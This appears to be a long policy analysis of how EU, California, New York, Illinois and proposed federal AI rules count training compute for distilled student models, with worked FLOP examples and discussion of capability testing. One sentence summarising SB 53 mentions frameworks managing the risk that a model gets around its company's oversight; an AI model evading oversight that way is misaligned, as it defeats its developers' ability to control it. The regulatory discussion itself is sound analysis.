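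These difficulties justify the exemption best when a student has many teachers, or teachers whose developers keep their figures secret. They are a weaker justification when a company distils its own model, because it knows how much compute the teacher's training used. Thresholds also do not normally require providers to work out how much each part of the compute contributed to a model's ability. A provider that fine-tunes its own base model counts all of the base model's training compute, however much of that model's ability the fine-tuning preserves. A better argument for the exemption is that it keeps the calculation short. The provider needs records of the compute the teacher used on this student's data, and it can ignore the teacher's own teachers.

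The exemption also does not release the teacher from regulation, even if a company keeps it in-house and sells only students. The Commission treats a model as placed on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Distilling a commercial model could well be such a process, though the guidelines do not give it as an example. If it is, an in-house teacher above 10^25 FLOP would have the systemic-risk duties.

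### Discarded samples and published data

If discarded samples count, the same amount of training data can produce very different compute totals. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter teacher writes 12 trillion tokens and the provider keeps one trillion to train the 8-billion-parameter student. The student's count is then about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If the teacher writes 13 trillion tokens and the provider still keeps one trillion, the count is about 1.04 × 10^25 and the law's presumption of systemic risk applies. Stricter selection may produce a better student, but it may also just mean that the teacher wrote a lot of poor text.

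Erben and colleagues object to counting generation partly because one provider might keep one answer in ten and another one in a hundred, so there is no stable amount of compute per answer. The Commission's approach is at least easy to apply, since the provider adds up all the compute the teacher used to generate answers, including those discarded. Counting only the answers the provider kept would also let it leave out most of the compute behind a heavily filtered dataset.

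Under the guidelines, a provider need not count compute used for experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded". If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it counts the compute for all 100, but if it discards the whole batch as a failed experiment, it counts none. In between, it has some room to decide whether discarded data came from an experiment or from producing the final dataset.

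Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because, as the Commission explains, such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for web pages that contain chatbot writing of unknown origin. But the exemption depends on whether the public can access the data, and the guidelines do not exclude data that the provider generated and published itself.

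Suppose the developer trains the student on 12 trillion tokens of private text generated by the teacher and discards none of it. The count is about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer posts the dataset online, the teacher's inference no longer counts and the total falls to about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the student's weights are the same.

Read literally, the guidelines let a provider lower its count by publishing its own dataset. They set no date by which the data must be public and do not include anything like the six-month rule that Casper and colleagues proposed for open resources. The Commission could still object that its reason for the exemption does not apply, because a provider would struggle to claim that it cannot recognise text it generated. Recital 111 also lists synthetic data generation without exempting public data. The question therefore remains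 open, and the guidelines provide for case-by-case assessment. They also leave open whether a provider that publishes only the samples it kept after filtering must still count the compute used on the rest.

A provider would rarely have reason to publish its data just to gain the exemption. Publication gives competitors the same training data, and counting the teacher's inference compute seldom brings a student's total near 10^25 FLOP, least of all when the student learns from a few hundred thousand reasoning answers. The exemption would matter mainly to a company that generates trillions of tokens for a small model or discards much of its teacher's output.

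### Weights bring their compute with them

If a provider merges existing models or starts a new one from existing weights, the Commission has the provider count the compute that trained those weights, as the consultation draft did. The 8-billion-parameter student is therefore still above the threshold if the developer makes it by pruning the teacher (cutting parts out of its network), but far below the threshold if the student starts from random parameters and learns from the teacher's text.

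The difference has a technical basis, because a pruned student starts with some of the teacher's trained parameters. But the rule gives a provider near the threshold a reason to start the student from random parameters instead of pruning the teacher, even if pruning would need less compute.

A pruned student that also learns from its former teacher comes under both provisions. The teacher's training counts because the student contains its weights, yet it is also on the list of exemptions because the teacher is a parent model. The more sensible reading is that distillation does not add the parent's training to the count, but including its weights still does. A provider might argue that the exemption overrides the rule on weights, because it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". That would be absurd, because a developer could then fine-tune a large model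 on the model's own outputs, call the model its own parent and remove almost all of its training from the count.

The guidelines set no minimum for how much a student must copy, and they don't provide for counting only a share of the teacher's training. The pruned student keeps 2 percent of the teacher's parameters, so a provider might want to count 2 percent of the teacher's training, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That division would be artificial, because the teacher's training adjusted the retained weights together with all the others.

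Combining several models creates the opposite problem. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They doubt that the combined model should be counted at the full sum of 10^26 FLOP. By default, they would count only the largest training compute of any single model, though they acknowledge that this could let a developer hide compute in many slightly smaller models. The Commission's wording appears to require the full sum.

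### Whether a provider's own student is the same model

For companies that distil their own models, a separate provision could make the student's count irrelevant. Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later develops "downstream of this large pre-training run" is part of the same model rather than a new one. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation, merging and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

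When a provider modified its own model, the April 2025 draft treated the result as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the compute at which the draft presumed a model to be general-purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final version has no such compute limit for the original provider.

If a distilled version is legally the same model as its teacher, it shares the teacher's status. A company with a teacher above 10^25 FLOP would then have systemic-risk duties for its in-house students too, however little compute they used. Students that other companies distilled from the same teacher would not inherit its status this way.

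Whether paragraph 23 applies that broadly depends on what "downstream" means. A pruned student is clearly downstream of its teacher's pre-training. The student in the worked example is a harder case, because it starts from random parameters and trains on a trillion tokens. The guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. The student's run arguably fits this definition. If it does, it begins a new lifecycle and the student is a new model. A third kind of student starts from the company's small base model and then learns from the large model's answers. It is downstream of the base model's pre-training, and arguably of the large model's as well.

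Paragraph 23 mentions distillation by name, which would be odd if most distilled students fell outside it. But if every in-house student were the same model as its teacher, the exemption for parent models would do little for companies that distil their own models, since the student would share the teacher's status. The two provisions fit together best if some in-house students, probably those with their own large pre-training runs, are separate models. This is an inference from the text, not something the Commission has stated.

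Law firms have read the guidelines differently. DLA Piper advises that distilled or quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "must take into account" the compute used to create the original, so a smaller version would count as general-purpose if the larger one did. This is right for quantised versions, because they contain the original's weights in another form. For distilled versions, the advice conflicts with the narrower definition that applies at 10^23 FLOP, unless paragraph 23 makes teacher and student the same model. DLA Piper cites no paragraph, does not separate in-house distillation from distillation by another company, and does not repeat the advice when it discusses systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) also reports the broad lifecycle rule, but does not conclude that distilled versions inherit compute.

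Under the guidelines, a teacher's training compute does not count toward a student that is a separate model and contains none of the teacher's weights. Whether a provider's own student is a separate model is open to interpretation.

Providers will not always prefer the narrow reading. If the student is the same model as its teacher, the provider can cover both in one continuing risk assessment and one set of documentation. It may also gain time, because the Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This applies throughout those models' lifecycle. A student released in 2026 might share that deadline if it counts as part of an older teacher, whereas a new model would have to comply from its release.

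### Revision and enforcement

The July 2025 text still appears to be in force. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the version of 18 July 2025. The Commission can withdraw or amend the guidelines, and it warned that the list of exempt compute may change as technology evolves. It can also change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but there is no sign that it has done so.

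Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, concludes that the Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. No published decision yet applies the distillation exemption or paragraph 23 to a particular student.

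The AI Office may have difficulty finding cases that would test the guidelines. A provider above the threshold must report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated it, but a provider whose student stays below the threshold doesn't have to. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, as a sign of under-reporting. A well-distilled student would fit that description even if its provider had counted everything the guidelines require, so the AI Office would have to ask about its teacher to distinguish distillation from under-reporting.

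## The case for counting only the student's own training

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that, on its most natural reading, counts only the compute used in the student's own training. A bill in Congress would do the same nationwide. None of the four texts mentions distillation. The rule follows from a sentence in California's SB 53 about how to count compute, which the drafters of the other three copied almost word for word.

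### One definition in four texts

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, classes a foundation model as a frontier model once its training compute passes 10^26 operations. That total includes the compute for "the original training run" and for later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning "or other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

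The same sentence on counting compute appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor.

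The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) changes one word of the sentence, from "material" to "substantial". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition suits the bill's rules on when to publish a new report, but it makes little sense in a compute count, because releasing weights takes no training compute. Read literally, it might also exclude a long run of further pre-training that left the model's deployment unchanged. The bill would give a new under secretary at the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could fix the problem.

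The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of early September. In late August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that committees had approved that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

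### Whether a teacher is a "preceding foundation model"

A large teacher is a foundation model that precedes its student, but that alone doesn't make its training count. The sentence concerns modifications that the developer applies *to* the preceding model, and distillation doesn't modify the teacher. Its weights are the same after it writes 800,000 answers as they were before. The sentence's two examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both adjust an existing model's weights, and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list, here "other material modifications", as covering things of the same kind.

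When DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on R1's answers, Qwen was the preceding foundation model, so the count for the resulting model includes Qwen's original training and DeepSeek's fine-tuning, but not R1's training. A developer that prunes a teacher and trains what remains, however, is modifying the teacher itself, so the teacher's training compute counts in full, as it does in the EU.

Two textual arguments support a wider reading. The sentence lists what the total "shall include", and lawyers do not normally treat a list introduced that way as complete. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A regulator could therefore argue that a student "was trained using" its teacher's compute even though the list leaves it out. This argument is more persuasive for the teacher's inference, which the developer runs to train this particular student, than for training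 that finished long before. But counting the inference would rarely change the result, because a 400-billion-parameter teacher would have to process 125 trillion tokens for its inference alone to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The argument for counting the teacher's inference is strongest when the teacher runs during the student's training. If the teacher grades the student's answers during reinforcement learning, the grading is arguably part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning that the law counts. If the teacher instead wrote a set of example answers a month earlier, the same amount of inference would look like data preparation.

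The purposes of SB 53 do not clearly favour the wider reading either. The legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York's original act had a separate clause for distilled models, which suggests that its drafters did not expect a compute count alone to cover them. The better reading is therefore probably that a teacher that supplies only outputs is not a preceding foundation model, though no court has ruled on the question.

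Even if a court counted the teacher's compute toward the student, the student's maker might still have no duties, because the duties fall on a "frontier developer". California and New York define that as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A startup that distils another company's model has itself used only a tiny fraction of that compute.

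Illinois and the federal bill are less clear, because they cover anyone who trains a frontier model using enough compute, without specifying who must have used it. A draft in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, would have treated an unaffiliated company that made a "modified or derivative version" of a frontier model as a frontier developer only if the company met the definition for that version. The word "derivative" was the closest any of these texts came to naming distilled models, but the enacted law omits the passage.

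The uncertainty matters mostly for fine-tuning. In Capitol Wolf's report on the Illinois bill, a commentator named Kudon says that smaller companies typically fall within the definition when they adapt open models that used the same compute. That is a plausible reading for a company that fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because the original run counts. It does not follow for a company that trains its own small model on the open model's answers. Davis Wright Tremaine advises that, under New York's law, companies that only use others' models or build applications on them, including through an API, are not frontier developers. Training a student on API answers goes beyond such use, but the student's maker still has not used 10^26 operations.

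The final version of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. SB 53 has no such minimum, so even a lightly fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer keeps the law from applying to everyone who makes one.

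### What a narrow count has in its favour

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The act directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. The own-training rule meets each of these criteria better than the rules that count a teacher's compute.

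The developer in the worked example can calculate in advance that training its student will take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the American threshold. A developer needs this figure early because it becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. The other two rules may require figures that it cannot know yet, such as how many of the teacher's answers it will discard or how much compute another company used. *Legal Considerations* describes how an uncertain definition leads some companies to comply when they don't need to and others to break the law unintentionally.

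A company that distils its own model gains less from this. The count of the student's own training is also not always predictable, because a company may keep fine-tuning a model for months after release, and each round adds to the total.

The student's own training compute is also easier to check, because its developer holds all the evidence. An auditor can compare the developer's chip records with the size of the model and the number of training tokens. If the student's weights are published, anyone can count the parameters and needs only the number of tokens to make a rough estimate. To add the teacher's compute, an auditor would first have to establish which models wrote the training data, which the weights do not record. The auditor would then have to get figures from companies that have no duty to cooperate.

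The narrow count also protects small developers from obligations triggered by the data they train on. Suppose a legislature adopted full inheritance without a floor, and a startup licensed a dataset that contained answers from a frontier model. The startup's own model would count as a frontier model even if it cost only a few thousand dollars to train, and the startup might not know. In California and New York, the startup would have to publish a short transparency report and report safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. The risk to small companies would be much greater under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would let the government fine any frontier developer up to $1 million per violation and would treat each day as a new violation.

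Finally, under the own-training rule, a token from a novel and a token from a chatbot add the same amount to the compute count. Developers therefore don't need lineage records, and regulators don't need to distinguish human text from synthetic text. The rule also avoids the EU's difficulties with published datasets and discarded samples. However, it gives developers an incentive to move compute out of the training run and into the data. A developer could have a large teacher write, check and rewrite every example for a small model, and none of the teacher's compute would count.

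### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

*Measuring Training Compute*, industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, treats compute as a stopgap until regulators can base thresholds on capabilities, and recommends how developers should measure it in the meantime. The Forum would count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, because capability depends mainly on the total number of operations. It would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.

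The Forum would exclude two kinds of work. The first is recomputation, in which a developer saves memory during the backward pass by repeating parts of the forward pass instead of storing the results. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the estimate from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. The Forum excludes recomputation because it does not make the model more capable, but Casper and colleagues' principle of counting work whether or not it was necessary would seem to include it. The second is work on versions of the model that the developer abandoned, on the ground that the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

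The brief does not discuss distillation, but one of its principles is closely related. If a developer joins several separately trained models and then trains them together, the Forum treats the result as a single model and counts all the compute. If the models only work side by side, like a chat model and a safety filter, it counts each one's compute separately. An ordinary teacher and student are never trained together, so this principle would also count only the student's own training.

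The Forum's reasons do not all support that result. A teacher's training, unlike recomputation, adds to what the student can do. The student also receives information from the teacher through text or logits, which is not true of an abandoned version. A supporter of full inheritance could accept both reasons and conclude that the teacher should count. The Forum also has an interest in the answer, because its members own many of the likely teachers and would have more models to report under full inheritance.

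Under another of the Forum's principles, a developer with several variants of one foundation model above a threshold would report only the best of them every six months. If regulators treated in-house students as variants, a company with ten students would not need to file ten reports. This partly answers the complaint that making students inherit their teacher's compute multiplies paperwork.

### Who still has duties when the student does not count

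The main objection to the own-training rule is that it leaves out distilled models. For example, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model under all four texts, but the same 8-billion-parameter student, starting from random parameters, would have to train on more than 2,000 trillion tokens to become one.

How much the public loses depends on whether the company that made the student also trained the teacher. A company that trained the teacher is already a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher, because the definition depends on training. A company that distilled someone else's teacher may never have trained a frontier model. The table applies SB 53 to both kinds of company. Duties marked "large" apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

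| Duty under SB 53 | Company that also trained the teacher | Company with no frontier model of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (large) | Yes, for the teacher | None |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (large) | Yes, for the teacher, even if unreleased | None |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Only if it releases the teacher | None |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required for the teacher, encouraged for the student | None |
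| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, for the teacher | None |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, including over dangers from the student | None under this law |

Large developers have substantial duties for models they use internally. Their frameworks must describe how they protect unreleased weights, decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and manage the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks. New York and Illinois have similar requirements. A company therefore can't escape regulation by keeping a frontier teacher internal and releasing only a small model.

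SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to outsiders. A company that keeps the teacher and sells only the student deploys no frontier model, so it does not have to publish a report on either. If it is a large developer, its customers can read its general framework, but it need not publish the results of any risk assessment for the model they are using. The state receives the company's summaries of risks from internal use in confidence.

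It is doubtful that a developer must assess what a teacher passes on to its students, even though using the teacher to write training data is plainly an internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident in which a *frontier model* does something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. If a student gave that help after release, the model in the incident would not be a frontier model. On a literal reading, the developer has to consider what the teacher might do inside the company but not what its students might do outside it.

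A large developer can voluntarily include its student models in its framework. It would then face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the students out. The whistleblower provisions are broader because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. They protect a safety employee who reports that a student is dangerous, provided the employer is a frontier developer.

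SB 53 leaves a company with no frontier model almost entirely uncovered. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but does not encourage other developers to report incidents involving theirs. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law also defines those incidents by reference to frontier models. The teacher's owner has duties concerning its own model, but not concerning a student model that an unrelated party trained.

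Whether a company owns the teacher is only a rough guide to which of these positions it is in. For example, a large laboratory that distils a rival's model still has all the duties that come with its own frontier models.

A legislature could close much of the same-owner gap without changing how compute is counted, by requiring a frontier developer to publish a transparency report for any foundation model it trains on the outputs of its own frontier models. The developer knows which models those are, so the duty would require no new compute calculations. New York's regulator may be able to do something similar by rule, since it can impose additional reporting or publication requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

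Models distilled from another company's teacher are harder to cover, and lowering the compute threshold is not a practical solution. The threshold would have to fall about two-thousandfold to cover the student in the example, which would put it below even the EU's guide figure for ordinary general-purpose models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but would have the power only to raise the threshold.

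## The case for testing the student or regulating its developer instead

All three counting rules assume that some total of operations will roughly indicate what a student can do. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers doubt that any total still can. They write that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, and the same number of operations can add much more ability with one of these methods than with another.

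Their clearest example is reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. The essay estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have barely changed the score. This estimate assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which the writers call only their best guess. Some of the gain also came from running o1 for longer on each question.

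Distillation causes the same difficulty. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The own-training rule would count it at 3 percent of its teacher's compute, and the full-inheritance rule at more than 103 percent. Full inheritance is the better guide to capability here, though not for very small students such as the phone model.

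Synthetic data is even harder to count, because models now do much more than write text for students to copy. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. A regulator could add up those operations, but researchers don't understand well how much ability each kind of compute adds or how the kinds interact. Suppose the developer in the worked example trained two students on a trillion tokens each from the same teacher, one on varied, difficult problems and the other on near-duplicates. The students would differ in ability but would have the same count under each rule.

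The essay recommends keeping compute as one input, along with research into better compute metrics, wider use of benchmarks and expert testing, and more regulation of applications or organisations. Regulating applications would work well for a student model that a hospital uses for diagnosis, since the hospital would have duties whatever the model's origin, but it would do little about someone who downloads a student model to get help with a weapon.

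The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also want the Commission to look beyond compute and explore thresholds based on capability. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Full inheritance would increase that number by adding small students.

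### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

The EU already has two procedures that can override a model's compute count. Under the Commission's guidelines, the count for the student in the worked example depends on how the developer made it. If the student started from random parameters, the count is about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and its provider has systemic-risk duties only if the student matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it. If the developer pruned it from the teacher, the count is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider has those duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise.

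| | Student started from random parameters | Student pruned from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | The provider, by notifying the Commission |
| Who has to make the case | The Commission | The provider |
| When the duties begin | At the latest, when the Commission informs the provider of its decision | When the model passes the threshold |
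| How the duties can end | The provider requests a reassessment, at the earliest after six months | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments |

The Commission can designate the first student only if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act's criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. A provider that wants a reassessment needs reasons that have arisen since the decision.

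The provider of the pruned student can submit actual or forecast benchmark results with its notification. The European Commission says it should also describe anything else that may affect the model's capabilities, such as its size and training techniques. The provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to safety measures, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. Its duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the compute inherited from the teacher would count against this student a second time.

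The counting rule therefore determines who must act first and who must supply the evidence, but not necessarily the student's final status. If the EU adopted full inheritance, the student that started from random parameters would move to the right-hand column. Its provider would have the duties until it successfully contested that classification. It would probably succeed, since a model with 8 billion parameters and a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B is unlikely to rival the best models of 2026. Under the present guidelines, a provider would have the duties as soon as its student matched the best models, even without designation. But only the compute thresholds require it to notify the Commission, so the Commission might not know that the duties applied.

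The standard for designation is also relative, because the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time. A student that can do everything a leading model could do two years earlier may therefore stay outside the category, even if that earlier model was dangerous, unless the student is used widely enough to have an equivalent impact. This makes designation better suited to a law about the most advanced models than to one about a fixed level of danger.

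California considered a weaker version in an early draft of SB 53, which would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers behind the frontier might pose substantial catastrophic risk. The law could not have covered those developers without a further act. The legislature dropped the provision, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS prefers designation to a clause that names distillation because developers may find other ways to make small models very capable. It suggests that Michigan add a designation power to its pending House Bill 4668.

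### Whether a student can rely on its teacher's assessment

Once a student has systemic-risk duties, its provider may not have to repeat all the work already done on the teacher. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way to comply, relaxes some of its requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. A company that showed the largest model to be safe could rely on that work for the smaller ones if it gave them similar safeguards.

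The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The teacher can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or if it has been through a full assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the teacher well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The student then has to meet three conditions:

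- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the student could cause the harm.
- The student scores no higher than the teacher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The provider knows of no difference, for instance in design, abilities or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

A student that is weaker than its teacher will pass on benchmarks, but the last condition is harder to meet. A student that learned chemistry from its teacher without learning to refuse dangerous requests would fail it, even with lower benchmark scores than the teacher. A company that sells access to the teacher through an API but publishes the student's weights would also have trouble meeting it, because the chapter lists release strategy and the removal of safeguards among the sources of risk.

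If a student qualifies, its provider does not have to have it tested by independent outside evaluators, give outside researchers free access after release or publish a summary of the risk report. If the student qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a provider's most capable models. The provider must still run its own evaluations, send the AI Office a report and justify the comparison. If the teacher later loses its status as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

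This arrangement mainly helps companies that distil their own models. The chapter assumes that a provider knows enough about a model if it developed the model itself or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company that has only bought answers through an API has far less information than that. An open teacher's weights are available, but its developer may not have published enough about how it was trained and tested.

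The chapter also applies only to models with systemic risk. The exemption makes no difference for the worked student that started from random parameters, because there are no duties to reduce. Some likely providers also haven't signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta, whose models served as the teacher and the starting points in DeepSeek's distillations of R1. If the duties applied to them, those companies would have to show compliance another way.

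### Rules based on the developer

A legislature could avoid both counting compute and testing models at the outset by regulating companies according to their size. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets its thresholds by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large frontier developer" has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and must also hire a licensed organisation to assess its risk management and report at least every six months.

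The spending figure includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, along with spending by affiliated companies. A company with heavy investor funding can meet the spending test before it earns much. But the bill requires a developer to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a company with almost no revenue would fall outside this tier however much it spent.

These tests do not currently cover students below 10^26 FLOP, because large developers must have a safety framework only for their frontier models. The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York have the same limit. To cover students, a legislature would have to require large developers to assess every general-purpose model they release. The developer would then have to assess the 8-billion-parameter student regardless of whether it had learned from logits, saved answers or human text, and nobody would need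 to trace its teacher.

Michigan's bill comes closer to this. According to CSIS, it sets thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP, and covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the ratio in New York's original act, training the student in the worked example would cost about $48,000, or about $850,000 with the teacher's inference included. Both figures are below $5 million, so even a very large company could release this student without duties under the bill.

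A developer's size is a poor guide to what its model can do when a small company distils someone else's model. A startup with $20 million in revenue and $30 million in development spending could train the same base model on the same saved answers as a large company and get nearly the same student. A rule for large developers would cover only the large company's version. Supporters of such rules can reply that large companies usually have more users and can better afford the testing. The number of users matters less if the startup publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then download and share the model.

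### Objections to testing

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test a model only once the model exists. This delay matters less for a student than for a new frontier model, because the student's training is short and its teacher gives some idea of what to expect. It matters more that testing happens before release, because the Commission may not hear of a student below the threshold until it is on the market, and designating it then cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release would solve this, but only if the law identified in advance which developers had to do it.

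The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Epoch AI points out that tools such as web search can raise a model's performance with no further training. Samwald and colleagues therefore require providers to try as hard as people who might misuse the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or letting it use more computation to answer. They consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. A provider has a reason to test half-heartedly if it wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk or show that a student is no more capable than its teacher, because a low score helps its case.

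Even careful testers may lack the right tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from common benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that concern the EU, and found that they matched poorly. This is a particular problem for the Code's comparison between student and teacher, which relies partly on lightweight benchmarks, because a student's lower scores offer little reassurance if the questions do not measure the danger. Supporters of testing can answer that even a mediocre test provides evidence about the student itself, while the teacher's compute is evidence about a different model.

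### Lineage as a reason to test

A regulator cannot test every model, so it needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Epoch AI suggests using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, not to predict exactly how capable they are. Regulators could likewise use a student's descent from a particular teacher to identify it for scrutiny when its own training compute falls below the threshold.

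Under such a rule, a developer that deliberately trained a general-purpose model on the outputs of a model above the threshold would declare this and run a short set of tests before release. If the scores were low, the rule would require nothing more. If they came close to those of the most advanced models, the regulator would order a full assessment and decide the student's status on the results, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

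Mistakes would do less harm than under full inheritance. A small chatbot with a very capable teacher would need one round of tests, whereas full inheritance would presume that it posed systemic risk and leave its provider to prove otherwise. A legislature could therefore set a low floor, or none, and would not have to decide how many generations of students to follow. Small developers would still need help paying for tests, and the regulator would have to check some results itself because developers would have a reason to make their models score low.

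The AI Office should already receive some of the information it needs to identify distilled models. Under the Code, a provider's report on a model with systemic risk must describe how the model has been used, including in the development of other models, so a signatory reporting on a large teacher should mention that it used the teacher for distillation. The report would not cover students that outsiders trained on answers bought through an API, and a company that had collected such answers without permission would have little reason to disclose it. To find those students, the AI Office would need other leads, such as unusually high scores for the declared compute or an alert from the scientific panel.

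## How much of a teacher's ability reaches the student

Adding a teacher's compute to a student's count makes sense only if that compute is evidence of what the student can do. In the most thorough test, Busbridge and colleagues at Apple ran several hundred distillations and fitted a formula for the student's performance. Their results suggest that a good teacher helps a student, but by far less than the teacher's training compute would imply. The evidence on students trained on a teacher's written answers is less complete, and very little evidence covers dangerous abilities.

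### Apple's scaling law

The Apple models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, without the ordinary training loss. The researchers scored each model by its loss on unseen text, where lower is better.

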